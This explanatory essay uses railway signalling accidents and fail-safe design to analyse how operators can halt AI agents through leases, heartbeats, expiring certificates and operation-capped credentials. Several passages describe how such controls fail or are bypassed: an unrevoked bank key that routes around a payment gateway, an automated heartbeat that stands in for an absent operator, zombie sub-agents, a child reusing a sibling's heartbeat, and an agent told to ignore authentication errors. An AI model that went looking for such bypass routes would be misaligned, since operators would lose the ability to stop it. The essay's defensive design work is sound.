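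*Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), a Europe's Rail specification for future traffic control, also distinguishes trains approaching an emergency area from those inside it. An approaching train can reach the required speed by the time it gets to the area's border.

The on-board computer acknowledges an emergency stop message and reports whether it accepted the stop. If it doesn't answer, the centre can repeat the message. Each stop has an identifier, so a repeat does not count as a second stop and the centre can later revoke the right one. Messages also carry a cryptographic check on their origin, which Poland's older radio-stop system lacks.

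In ERA's handbook, an accepted emergency stop does not expire. The cab display shows it until somebody revokes it, and the signaller must revoke it before authorising the train to restart. ETCS lets permission to move expire but keeps the stop in force, which avoids the fault in which a two-minute halt command expires before it reaches the agent.

Acknowledgements and the limit on silence protect against different faults. If the network loses only the emergency stop, later messages still reach the train, so the limit on silence never passes. The centre detects the missing acknowledgement and sends the stop again. If the whole link is down, resending the stop doesn't help, and the train depends on the end of authority, any section timers and the limit on silence already stored in its computer.

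That protection works best against other trains. The centre keeps the authorised track reserved, so a train that never receives the stop should not meet another one before the end of its authority. The protection is weaker against a new obstacle inside the authority. Suppose a landslide blocks the line 3,000 metres ahead just after the centre creates the last message to get through. With the 20-second limit, the train stops 700 metres short. Unless the driver sees the landslide and brakes, the train hits it at nearly 60 km/h with the German setting, and at 160 km/h with the Swedish setting or no reaction. A fixed end of authority prevents the train from running indefinitely, but only a shorter limit on silence, or shorter authorities, would reduce the risk from new obstacles.

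### Planned gaps in the radio

Some loss of radio contact is expected, because a tunnel or deep cutting may have no coverage. Under ERA's handbook, the reaction to lost contact does not apply in areas identified as radio holes.

Without the exemption, trains could not cross a four-kilometre radio hole at normal speed under the German limit. A train at 160 km/h needs 90 seconds to cross, but its brakes would come on after 40. Even with nothing wrong, every train would stop about 3,190 metres in, where no new authority could reach it by radio.

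The exemption applies only inside an area that the railway has marked in advance, and the computer knows the train's position without the radio. The end of authority still applies there, so to cross this radio hole without slowing down, the train must enter with permission for at least 5,410 metres, which covers the hole and the distance needed to brake beyond it. The drawback is that an emergency stop cannot reach the train for a minute and a half.

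If the radio fails outside a marked radio hole and the driver cannot restore the connection, the signaller can authorise the train to pass the end of its authority. The driver then takes responsibility for the line ahead and may travel at no more than 40 km/h under both the German level 2 and the Swedish settings. Sweden also limited such a movement to 10 kilometres, while Germany set no distance limit.

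### What software can copy

Three parts of this design carry over to AI agents: limited permission, a local clock and the power to refuse actions locally. A payment gateway could allow the invoice agent at most twenty payments, worth no more than £10,000 in total, before 12:01. The time limit makes this permission a lease, and the other limits cap the damage even if the gateway's clock is wrong. The gateway needs its own clock so that the permission expires even if no message arrives. It also needs to be able to refuse payments locally, and the on-board computer is a good model for this because it can brake a train but not drive it.

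These measures don't make the software itself reliable. UNISIG, a group of signalling equipment makers, records less obvious dangers in its 279-page *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022), which it does not claim is complete. It attributes some to shortcomings in the ETCS specification and others to how railways fit ETCS into their wider signalling. A movement authority can also have the correct end point but lack a speed restriction that should have come with it, as happened on the Cambrian line in Wales.

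The braking curve is much harder to adapt to AI agents. A train slows gradually, its stopping distance can be calculated, and the track where it will stop is already reserved. An agent moving customer records between databases has no comparable speed to reduce. If it halts halfway, some customers may be in both databases and others in neither, while staff keep editing the records. The agent may need two more steps or two thousand to reach a point where it can safely wait, and no general formula gives the number. Its designers have to choose these points in advance and make sure the agent has enough permission left to reach the next one.

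## Railway accidents in which the fail-safe design failed

Trains ran into the backs of other trains at Clapham Junction in London in 1988, at Fort Totten in Washington in 2009 and near Wenzhou in China in 2011, killing 84 people in total. All three railways used track circuits meant to stop trains when a signal ceased, but in each case something else replaced the missing signal.

### Clapham Junction: a second path for the current

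At about 8:10 on the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train rounded a curve near Clapham Junction station and hit a stationary one. It then struck an empty train coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. The official inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), traced the cause to an old wire in a relay room almost a mile from the signal.

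The signal behind the stationary train was two weeks old. It was supposed to show red when a train occupied either of two stretches of track beyond it. Each stretch had its own relay, and the current that held the signal at yellow or green had to pass through the contacts of both relays. In the old wiring, the current passed through only one of these relays and then along a wire straight to a fuse. On 27 November, a technician connected new wires that took it through the second relay as well. He should have disconnected the old wire at both ends, but he left it attached at the fuse and pushed the other end aside without shortening it, tying it back or taping the bare metal.

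The signal worked until 11 December, when the same technician replaced a neighbouring relay. The work disturbed the old wire, which touched its former terminal again and let current bypass the second relay. When a train entered the nearer stretch, that relay dropped as it should, but the signal still received current and stayed at yellow or green.

The next morning 28 trains passed safely because the gaps between them were long enough. The driver of the 29th was about 30 yards from the signal when he saw it change from green to red. It changed because the train ahead had just reached the farther stretch, whose relay still worked. He could not stop before passing the signal. As the rules required, he then stopped and telephoned the signalman, who said that nothing was wrong with it. The driver assumed that the signal, now behind him, was red. As he put the telephone down, the next train hit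 his at about 35 mph.

The signalman then set every signal he controlled to red, but the faulty one was automatic, so he could not change it. It showed yellow as a fourth train approached, and the train stopped 60 yards from the wreckage because its driver saw the danger.

The signal box had correctly registered the track as occupied because it took that information from the relay. Nothing in the box compared the relay's state with what the signal was showing. A British Rail director told the inquiry that even if an earlier driver had reported something odd, the signalman would probably have assumed it was a right-side failure.

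A test of the signal on 27 November would probably have found nothing wrong either, because the old wire was not yet touching its terminal. A wire count would have exposed the old wire, because the diagram showed one wire at the fuse and there were two. In a wire count, someone other than the installer compares the wires at each terminal with the diagram. The department's written instructions required this count, but nobody did it. Hidden found that the technician had left old wires in this state throughout his sixteen years on the railway, that many colleagues did the same, and that no supervisor had corrected him.

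The equivalent failure in an AI agent is an old key that nobody revoked. Suppose the invoice agent used to pay suppliers directly with a key issued by the bank, and its designers later added a gateway that checks for the operator's permission. If the bank still accepts the old key, the agent can pay suppliers even when the gateway blocks payment. The operator's screen gets its information from the gateway, so it will not show these payments.

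Deleting the key from the agent's settings is like pushing the wire aside, because a backup or a forgotten script may hold another copy. Cancelling the key at the bank is like disconnecting the wire at the fuse. A drill in which the operator halts the agent will pass if the agent happens to use only the gateway that day, so somebody also needs to list the keys the bank accepts and check them against the design.

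The comparison is weaker on how the second path comes into use. At Clapham, somebody had to knock the wire against the terminal by accident, and it then carried current immediately. A key does nothing until a program presents it, but this may not make it safer, because many programs automatically try another credential when the first one fails, and an agent trying to finish a task may search for one.

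Inspecting British Rail's wiring was only part of the remedy. Ford, in *A temporary wire left in place*, counts 91 recommendations from the inquiry, two of which required every new scheme to have one identified person in overall charge and a project manager reporting to that person. The inquiry also considered automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal. An additional brake does not help if it relies on the same false information, and *Clapham Junction*, a web page about the accident, points out that the false feed could have misled that system too.

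In 2017 a temporary wire left in place caused a collision at London Waterloo. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch noted the similarities to Clapham and warned that the industry might be forgetting the lessons of that accident.

### Fort Totten: a false "track clear" signal

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train struck a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 to hospital. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

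The Metro's track circuits used a coded signal at an audible frequency instead of Robinson's steady current. A transmitter in a control room sent the signal to one end of a section, and a receiver collected it from the other. If the signal came back with the right strength and coding, the receiver energised a relay to indicate that the track was clear. When a train was in the section, its wheels diverted the signal and the relay dropped.

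In the faulty circuit, the transmitter's amplifier also produced bursts of unwanted oscillation, which reached the receiver through the metal racks that held the modules instead of through the rails. The bursts were in time with the transmitter's coded signal, so the receiver responded to them as if they were that signal, and the relay stayed up while a train stood on the track.

The trouble began on 17 June, when a crew replaced a component between the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. In later tests, the false reading appeared at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60, although all three settings were within the normal range.

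For five days the circuit failed to detect nearly all trains. The Metro sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, and a train that received none had to stop. This part of the system failed closed, but most trains had enough momentum to coast into the next section, where the commands returned. On 22 June one train was following another closely and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although it was permitted to go 45. It lost its commands and stopped with its whole length inside the section, which was 738 feet long.

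The train behind had also stopped, because the system had detected the first train as it approached the faulty section. After 39 seconds the system no longer detected the first train, and the same false "clear" that had stopped that train led the system to command the second to run at 55 mph. The second train was running automatically, and a curve and a fence hid the train ahead. Its driver applied the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision.

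The control centre's software raised alarms about the circuit. But each week, across the network, it also produced about 3,000 alarms for track that wrongly appeared vacant and 5,000 for track that wrongly appeared occupied, or about one every 75 seconds. About 100 of the network's 3,000 track circuits accounted for most of them. The Metro had classified these alarms as minor, so the software acknowledged and deleted them if no controller responded within a minute. The NTSB concluded that the volume would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. It was also unclear what they were supposed to do about such an alarm.

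Maintenance staff had more opportunity to catch the fault. The crew that replaced the component reported that the circuit kept switching between vacant and occupied, and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the accident. Work that affected train movements took priority. A supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." Under that priority, a fault that wrongly permits movement ranks low because the trains are still running.

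A second crew checked the circuit by placing a wire across the rails near the transmitter end, and the relay dropped. When investigators repeated the test in the middle of the section after the accident, the relay did not drop. The Metro already knew about this weakness. In 2005, another circuit near Rosslyn station had failed to detect two stopped trains in succession, and the drivers behind them had braked by hand, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short. The Metro then told its technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well, but the technicians investigators interviewed in 2009 did not know about the instruction.

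Its engineers had also written software to search old records for trains that the track circuits had stopped detecting. They reasoned that a four-car train could not completely leave a section within three seconds of reaching the next, so any record of one doing so meant that the circuit had stopped detecting it. They recommended running the search every month, but a manager later found no documents showing that anyone had.

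Hersman, a member of the NTSB's board, told Congress that the report made 23 recommendations. They included removing every module of the type involved, inspecting the circuits regularly and analysing every foreseeable way the system could lose track of a train. The NTSB had already urged the Metro to check its occupancy data in real time. Later in 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found the same kind of coupling in 82, though only eight had a false signal strong enough to need correction.

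For agents, the counterpart is a heartbeat that continues without an overseer. A heartbeat is a message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is alive and still consents. Suppose the payment gateway lets the invoice agent continue only while the gateway receives a heartbeat every minute from the operator's office. To avoid false stops, an engineer has a scheduled program send it. The heartbeat then continues even if the operator goes home or falls ill at the desk.

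In both cases the signal bypasses what it is meant to check. The oscillation showed only that the transmitter was working, not what state the rails were in, and the scheduled heartbeat shows that a program is running whatever the operator is doing. A digital signature would not help, because the program holds the real key. Requiring the operator to act before each heartbeat helps more, although people can press a button without looking at anything else.

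Nobody at the Metro intended the oscillation or knew that it could imitate the signal, whereas an engineer who automates a heartbeat does so deliberately. In that respect the engineer is closer to the American railway staff who added batteries to a dirty track circuit until it stopped showing danger. An automated heartbeat is also easier to find than an oscillation, because a tester can take the operator away and see whether the messages stop.

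### Wenzhou: an old reading that nobody withdrew

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. China's State Council published its investigation that December.

A computer at Wenzhou South station controlled the nearby signals and sent approaching trains data on whether the line was clear. It got train positions from an input unit connected to the track circuits. Lightning blew a fuse in the input unit's power supply, and the readings stopped. The computer kept using the last ones, from when the line was empty.

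The lightning also disrupted a track circuit on the approach to the station. When a train from Hangzhou reached it, the train's equipment received abnormal codes and applied the brakes. The driver could override this and proceed slowly by sight, but he needed more than seven minutes and several attempts to get moving. The computer still recorded the stretch as empty, so it set the signals behind him to green and signalled to the next train that the line was clear. That train was travelling at 99 km/h when it hit the first, which was moving at about 16 km/h.

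Station staff had noticed a fault on that stretch most of an hour earlier, and trains kept running while technicians worked on it. The investigators blamed serious flaws in the equipment's design, lax vetting before it entered service and poor handling of the emergency. They called for stricter control over how railways develop and approve such equipment.

The input unit had stopped sending data, a kind of fault that a fail-safe design should handle well. But the computer used an old value in place of the missing input, so the signals did not reflect the failure. A relay could not have done this without a further fault, because its contacts open when the current stops, whereas a stored value stays the same until a program changes it.

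An agent's gateway has the same fault if it treats a cached policy as current. The gateway keeps a local copy of what the operator allows, and a separate program updates it. If that program crashes, the gateway still has a valid-looking copy that permits payments. The gateway cannot detect a broken connection unless it checks when the copy last changed.

This comparison is closer than the other two because both systems are computers relying on a stored value. The same remedy also applies: the gateway can record when the operator issued the policy and refuse payments once the policy is too old, much as ETCS measures silence from the creation of the last message. The time must come from the operator's end, because if a local program stamps the copy with the current time at each reading, the policy will always look new.

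A stored track status is wrong more often than a stored agent policy. A busy line changes from empty to occupied every few minutes, but an operator may leave an agent's permissions alone for months. An old policy will therefore usually be correct, and a gateway that never checks the policy's age may work for a long time before anyone notices the missing check.

Fort Totten suggests that safety equipment should sometimes rely on memory, although Wenzhou might suggest that it never should. The Metro calculated speed commands from the latest readings alone, so a train could disappear between two sections without affecting the calculation. *Automatic Train Control Technology* describes a backup on San Francisco's BART network that keeps a section marked as occupied until a train is detected two sections farther on. The stopped train at Fort Totten never reached the section after the faulty one.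 Under a rule like BART's, the section before the faulty one would therefore have remained marked as occupied, and the train behind would have stayed where it was.

BART's backup kept its record of a train until it had evidence to clear it, whereas the Wenzhou computer kept its record that no train was there without requiring any new evidence. For the invoice agent, as in ETCS, a stored halt should stay in force until the operator lifts it, while a stored permission should expire.

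### Rust, leaves and light trains

Rust or crushed leaves can also insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so that the track circuit fails to detect the train even though every component of the circuit works. Rail Engineer, a British trade magazine, describes these conditions in detail.

Light rust is worst when dry, because moisture weakens it and lets the wheels squeeze it aside. Showers followed by a drying wind are therefore bad, and so is a long period without trains. In autumn, passing trains draw fallen leaves under their wheels and crush them into a pulp that insulates the rail. A gale makes this worse by bringing down many leaves at once while they are still full of sap. Sand can also insulate the rail where locomotives drop too much of it for grip.

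Some improvements to trains have made the problem worse. Older brakes pressed blocks against the wheel's running surface and roughened it, which helped the wheel break through the dirt. Disc brakes leave that surface smooth. Lighter trains wear the track less but press less firmly on the rust. Neither change affects the signalling equipment, so an engineer who inspects only the track circuit would miss why it has become less reliable.

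Staff can also create this danger, as those who added batteries did. If they increase the supply to overcome leakage through wet ground, they need to test the circuit again once the ground dries.

The equivalent for an agent is a monitor that treats a lack of recorded activity as proof that the agent has stopped. For example, the clerk might take over the invoices whenever the gateway has logged no payments for a minute. But the agent may still be paying through a supplier's website, which the gateway does not record, or it may have started a program that will pay in an hour. In either case, the clerk and the agent could both pay the same invoices.

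A track circuit provides better evidence than this log in one respect, because the current in an empty section shows that the wires and battery work, whereas an empty log could mean that the agent is idle or that the logging has failed. A test entry every minute would prove that the log works, but it would not reveal payments made elsewhere.

Railways have two remedies that could be adapted for agents. Many modern trains carry a track circuit assister, which induces a voltage between wheel and rail to help the track circuit detect the train. An agent could similarly have to announce each task before it receives the credentials to carry it out. The other remedy is the axle counter, which British railways now prefer for new schemes. It does not depend on electrical contact through the wheels, and after a power failure it shows the section as occupied until staff have checked that it is empty.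 A register could count an agent's tasks as they start and finish, and show the agent as active whenever the count is lost. It would still miss any task that bypassed it.

### Faults that do not look like silence

A fail-safe default protects only against faults that leave the component making the decision without a signal, such as a broken wire or a lost heartbeat. The stray feed, the oscillation and the stale reading all gave that component a signal to proceed, so they never triggered the default. A shorter time limit would not have helped. If the gateway waits ten seconds instead of a minute before it stops payments, a cut cable lets through at most two invoices instead of ten, but an unrevoked bank key lets through as many as before.

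These accidents do not make stopping on silence a mistake. Investigators examine the collisions that happen, but nobody keeps a similar record of the collisions that a dropped relay prevented. Hidden found that the old relays at Clapham had an enviable reputation for reliability and played no part in the accident. A signalling system that failed open would have been vulnerable to the same stray wire and to every broken wire.

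These faults are hard to notice in normal operation because they do not interrupt service. Testers have to create the dangerous condition deliberately and check that the system withdraws permission to proceed. The railway test for Wenzhou in the table is inferred from how the equipment failed.

| Fault | Railway test | Test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A second path, as at Clapham Junction | Count the wires and compare them with the diagram | Halt the agent, then try a payment with every key the bank lists |
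| An imitation signal, as at Fort Totten | Connect the rails at several points, including the middle | Remove the operator and check that the heartbeat stops |
| A stale reading, as at Wenzhou | Cut power to the input unit and check that the signals turn red | Stop policy updates and time how long payments continue |
| Activity that does not register, as on rusty rails | Run a light train over the section and check that it appears | Start a harmless task outside the gateway and check that the monitor reports it |

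Even thorough testing covers only the faults that somebody has thought of. The NTSB wrote that fail-safe design requires the designer to foresee every catastrophic failure and plan for it. The Washington Metro commissioned an analysis of possible collision causes in 1980, but the analysis did not examine failures inside the track circuits. When engineers replaced the equipment at Rosslyn in 2005, they still did not know why it had failed to detect two trains. One of them kept the old modules in his office. Investigators tested the modules in 2009 and found the same oscillation as at Fort Totten.

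## Permission that expires: leases and heartbeats for AI agents

The computer at Wenzhou kept using an old reading because nothing made the reading expire. A lease expires unless somebody renews it, and train movement authorities with timers work the same way. The general theory of leases comes from the problem of keeping copies of computer files up to date.

### A promise with an end time

Workstations that share files on a server run faster if each keeps copies of the files it uses most. A copy becomes out of date when somebody changes the original, and the message announcing the change might not arrive. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* that the server attach a lease to each copy. The lease guarantees that nobody will change the file during its term without the workstation's approval.

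Their example is a workstation that runs a typesetting program. The server sends the program with a ten-second lease. If the user runs it again five seconds later, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it must check with the server, which extends the lease and supplies the new version if there is one. When somebody submits a new version while workstations hold leases, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and a workstation that approves discards its copy. If a workstation does not answer, the server waits for its lease to run out and then installs the new version.

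An unreachable workstation can therefore delay a change by at most one lease term, and it never uses the old file after the change. In the invoice example, the payment gateway holds the lease, and the clerk's takeover is the change that has to wait.

The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton use for comparison, relied on something more like a stop command, a notice its server sent to workstations when a file changed. If the notice could not get through, the server made the change anyway, and a workstation could keep using the old file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

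A leaseholder can renew when it next needs the file, or renew in advance to avoid the wait. If it renews in advance, an idle workstation keeps sending requests for files that nobody is using. For files that everyone reads and hardly anyone changes, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server broadcast one extension to all workstations at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to end. An operator could halt a thousand agents in the same way, even if no stop command reached them.

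Leases also simplify recovery from a crash. A server that has lost its record of the leases it granted can wait for the longest term it ever grants, after which they will all have expired. If the operator's system crashes and nobody knows which agents had permission, the operator needs to wait only that long.

Short leases added little server traffic. In a recording of file traffic on the V system, a research operating system at Stanford, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed for checking copies to a tenth of the number without leases. Total server traffic was less than 5 per cent higher than it would have been with unlimited leases. The recording covered one workstation recompiling one program, and Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that they had little experience of leases in daily use.

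### What a wrong clock does

The server sets the term, but both machines have to time it, because its expiry determines when the workstation must stop using its copy and when the server may go ahead with a change. The guarantee holds despite lost messages, crashes and partitions, but a bad clock can break it.

| Clock error | Effect on the file system | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
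| The issuer's clock runs fast | The server changes the file too early | The clerk takes over while the agent is still paying |
| The holder's clock runs slow | The workstation uses its copy for too long | The agent pays after its permission has ended |
| The issuer's clock runs slow | The change waits longer than necessary | The clerk waits longer than necessary |
| The holder's clock runs fast | The workstation renews too often | The agent may stop between renewals |

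To stay on the safe side, the holder should treat its lease as shorter than the issuer does. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as

*t*₍holder₎ = *t*₍issuer₎ − delivery time − *ε*

where *ε* is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If a 35-second lease takes half a second to arrive and the allowance is one second, the gateway may approve payments for 33.5 seconds.

A lease can end at a set time of day or after a set duration. If it ends at 12:00:35 and the gateway's clock is 30 seconds behind, the agent gets an extra 30 seconds, enough for five invoices. If it lasts 35 seconds instead, only the clock's speed matters, and a clock that runs 1 per cent slow adds about a third of a second. Gray and Cheriton point out that leases can work this way as long as there is a known limit to how fast the clocks drift.

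The gateway can safely count the 35 seconds from when it sent its request, because the operator cannot have granted the renewal before then. Counting from the arrival of the renewal message would be unsafe, as with the ETCS limit on silence.

### Why the web moved from revocation towards expiry

Web certificates have long shown what happens when a system relies on revocation. A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links a website's name to a public key, and a browser uses it to check that it has reached the real site. A thief who copies the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the authority needs a way to cancel, or revoke, it early. Browsers could check a published list of revoked certificates or ask the authority about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

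Browser makers had to decide what to do when the authority did not answer a revocation check. Web engineers call refusing the connection hard-fail and carrying on soft-fail, which correspond to failing closed and failing open. Browsers almost always failed open. ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a security engineer's blog post, describes a test using a program that passed on encrypted web traffic but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 removed only the mark for sites that had passed extra identity checks, and Chrome 12 showed a warning that the engineer expected many people to ignore.

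The browser makers had good reasons. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) lists several:

- Some checks fail at random, and every such failure would have blocked a working website.
- Hotel networks often require a login through an encrypted page but block access to the status service until the guest has logged in.
- An attacker could have taken down a large part of the web by flooding one authority's status service with traffic.

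But failing open made the revocation checks almost useless against the attack they were meant to stop. ImperialViolet (2012) compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. To use a stolen key, a thief has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance with a fake wireless network, and a thief who can do that can usually block the revocation check too.

The same 2014 post describes a case where failing open does less harm. A thief who emails a program signed with a stolen key does not need to control the victim's network, so the revocation check will probably get through. Failing open does more harm when the event that makes the check necessary also disables it. This can easily happen with an AI agent. An agent that wrongly reconfigures a company's network may create the emergency and cut its own control link with the same command.

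The 2011 post had already proposed certificates that last only a few days: "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." A browser could then reject a cancelled certificate by checking the date. If the authority went down for six hours, hardly anyone would notice, because sites would have renewed beforehand. Under hard-fail checking, the same outage could disable much of the web. A lease also fails closed, but only when it expires, which leaves time to repair the link.

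The industry took more than a decade to move in this direction. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, the body of certificate authorities and browser makers that sets the industry's rules, voted to make OCSP optional and to allow short-lived certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *The slow death of OCSP*. In April 2025, the forum passed *Ballot SC081v3* with no votes against. The ballot cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029, according to Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. According to the ballot text, revocation depends on several parties acting in time and often fails, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

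Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, went further by turning off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, and it now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since Let's Encrypt could see from each query which website somebody was visiting. In January 2026, it made 160-hour certificates available to anyone who requests them (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*).

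Few sites have switched to shorter-lived certificates so far. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, reports that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 in 2028. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) advises sites to renew after about two-thirds of the lifetime. With a 160-hour certificate, a site that follows this advice has about 53 hours to fix a failed renewal before the certificate expires.

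Agents act too quickly for leases this long. In 160 hours, the invoice agent would pay 96,000 invoices. A lease that lasts seconds limits the damage but leaves only seconds to get a renewal through.

### Heartbeats for agents that create other agents

When an agent delegates work, its operator may have to stop many sub-agents too. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a token that lets it change a company's software for an hour. The operator discovers that the assistant is writing insecure code and shuts it down, but the sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, keep working until their tokens expire. Deochake proposes making every sub-agent prove, each time it uses a service, that its parent was running a moment ago.

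The protocol has four steps:

1. The parent creates a key and a credential for the child. The credential includes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, that ties this child to the parent's public heartbeat key. The services that the child will use store the same public key.
2. Every ten seconds the parent numbers the current interval, signs a hash of that number and its public heartbeat key, and sends the result to its children. This heartbeat takes up about 168 bytes.
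3. When the child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat, so nobody can record the answer and use it again later.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child signed the random number.

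The service needs only the stored key and its own clock for these checks, so it can still refuse the child when a network partition cuts it off from the operator, the parent and any central register.

If the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the operator shuts the parent down a moment later, the children lose access at 12:00:40, because the services accept that heartbeat in its own ten-second interval and the next three. They lose access at the same time if the parent stops at 12:00:09. The children therefore keep access for roughly 30 to 40 seconds after the parent stops, plus any time by which a service's clock is behind. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings, and 7.8 seconds, against a limit of 8, with heartbeats every two seconds. A service clock that was 30 seconds behind increased the 40 seconds to 70.

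The age check also has to reject heartbeats dated in the future. The printed algorithm rejects only old ones, although Deochake reports that the software refused both old and future-dated heartbeats in tests. The protocol's optional stop message is a heartbeat with the highest possible interval number. Under the printed algorithm, a child that received this message could present it to a service as a heartbeat that never expires.

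Shutting down the top agent removes authority from every level at about the same time. In one test of 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy, the last agents on the three lower levels lost access 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds after the top agent stopped, within the test's 20-second limit. If each level had stopped only after the one above it lost its authority, the delays would have added up.

Halting a single child looks less secure. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that child while its siblings keep receiving them. But all the children receive the same heartbeat, and the published checks don't prevent the excluded child from using a sibling's copy. In some versions of the system, agents even pass heartbeats to one another.

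### What the swarm experiments measured

Deochake also tested the protocol on agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents reviewed code, edited files, queried a database and ran commands in an isolated environment. In the main comparison, five workers were making continuous requests when Deochake shut down their supervising agent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more requests in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more requests over 11.9 seconds before stopping.

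In both cases the workers made about four requests a second, so the protocol reduced the damage only by closing the window sooner. Deochake's chart of requests after shutdown shows 175 for ordinary tokens and none for heartbeats, but it counts the heartbeat requests only after the window had closed. The claimed 90-fold improvement comes from comparing 40 seconds with tokens that last an hour. Compared with five-minute certificates, which Deochake also lists, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

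Another test shows the advantage of having the service do the checking. Deochake instructed an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only protection was a filter inside the agent's own software, the agent made 20 successful requests after the shutdown. Under the heartbeat protocol, it kept trying after the window closed, but all ten of its requests failed.

The protocol can also cut off agents that nobody meant to stop. Deochake simulated 100 child agents over 100 heartbeat intervals. When the network lost 10 per cent of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. At 1 per cent loss they wrongly refused 0.01 per cent, but no child missed two heartbeats in a row, so missing four in a row cannot explain those refusals. They probably came from children that missed their first heartbeat and had no permission to present, so an agent should start work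 only once it holds a valid permission.

Deochake suggests that a parent could reduce such refusals by signing heartbeats for future intervals in advance. At 10 per cent loss, three spare heartbeats cut the refusal rate from 0.15 to 0.01 per cent. Deochake presents this as no less safe, but the children can still use the spares after the parent has stopped. Three spares would extend the children's permission by up to 30 seconds.

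These simulations dropped each heartbeat independently of the others, and almost all the tests ran on one Apple computer. Deochake did not test failures that hit many agents or an entire region at once.

Another weakness of the design is that the parent is itself an agent, and its heartbeats stop only when somebody stops it. If a partition cuts off the operator but leaves the parent, the children and the services connected to one another, the heartbeats and the work continue. To prevent this, the operator's own system would have to sign the topmost heartbeat, so that the parent also loses its authority when the operator's heartbeats stop. Even then, a program could send that heartbeat automatically with nobody watching. A thief who copies a parent's heartbeat key can also forge heartbeats until the services receive a message telling them to reject the key, so stopping the thief still depends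 on ordinary revocation.

Some heartbeats travel in the opposite direction and do not grant permission. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), agents send heartbeats to a server that displays their condition. If an agent misses 2.5 intervals, the server marks it as unreachable. An agent with a ten-second interval would be marked after 25 seconds, but if only its connection had failed, it might still be paying invoices. Under the draft, agents also report a counter that rises as their work advances, because a separate part of the program can keep sending heartbeats after the main part has frozen.

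### Counting actions instead of seconds

A lease limits how long an agent can act after a stop command is lost, but the damage also depends on how fast the agent acts. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* gives the limit on damage as *v* × *T*, where *v* is the agent's speed and *T* is the length of the lease. In the paper, Parakhin simulated an agent performing 100 operations per tick, an arbitrary unit of time, and withdrew the agent's permission at the start. The table gives the number of unauthorised operations under each method.

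| How the permission ends | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| A central service sends a revocation, which takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| The agent checks every 23 ticks, with 1 tick of network delay | 100 × 24 | 2,400 |
| A 60-tick lease runs out | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| The credential is valid for only 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent never changed speed. They confirm the arithmetic but give no evidence about how real agents behave. The figure for the central service also assumes that the revocation arrives. If the network loses it and nobody resends it, that method has no limit.

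With the 50-operation credential, the agent must request a new one after its fiftieth operation, and the central service refuses if the operator has withdrawn permission. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but still performs only 50 operations. This helps most when the fault that calls for a halt also speeds up the agent. Suppose a software error puts the invoice agent into a loop that pays 100 invoices a second. A 35-second lease would permit 3,500 payments, but limiting each lease to ten payments would reduce that to ten.

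A rate limit is weaker than a lease or a heartbeat because it slows the agent down but never ends its permission. An agent that missed a stop command could keep making payments at the permitted rate.

Limiting a credential by number of operations does not always prevent more unauthorised operations than limiting it by time. In Parakhin's banking simulation, ten agents each acted in about half of the ticks. Credentials limited to 60 operations allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, slightly more than the 29.9 under a 120-tick lease. A slow agent may also take a long time to use up its allowance. An agent that makes one payment a day with a 50-use credential could keep paying for seven weeks after a halt.

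The two limits work well together because the permission ends when the agent reaches either one. The number of unauthorised actions therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the allowance *n* and *v* × *T*.

Another of the paper's comparisons is less useful. In it, a limit on operations did 184 times better than a lease when a monitor detected strange behaviour and withdrew permission. But the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could not expire before the simulation ended.

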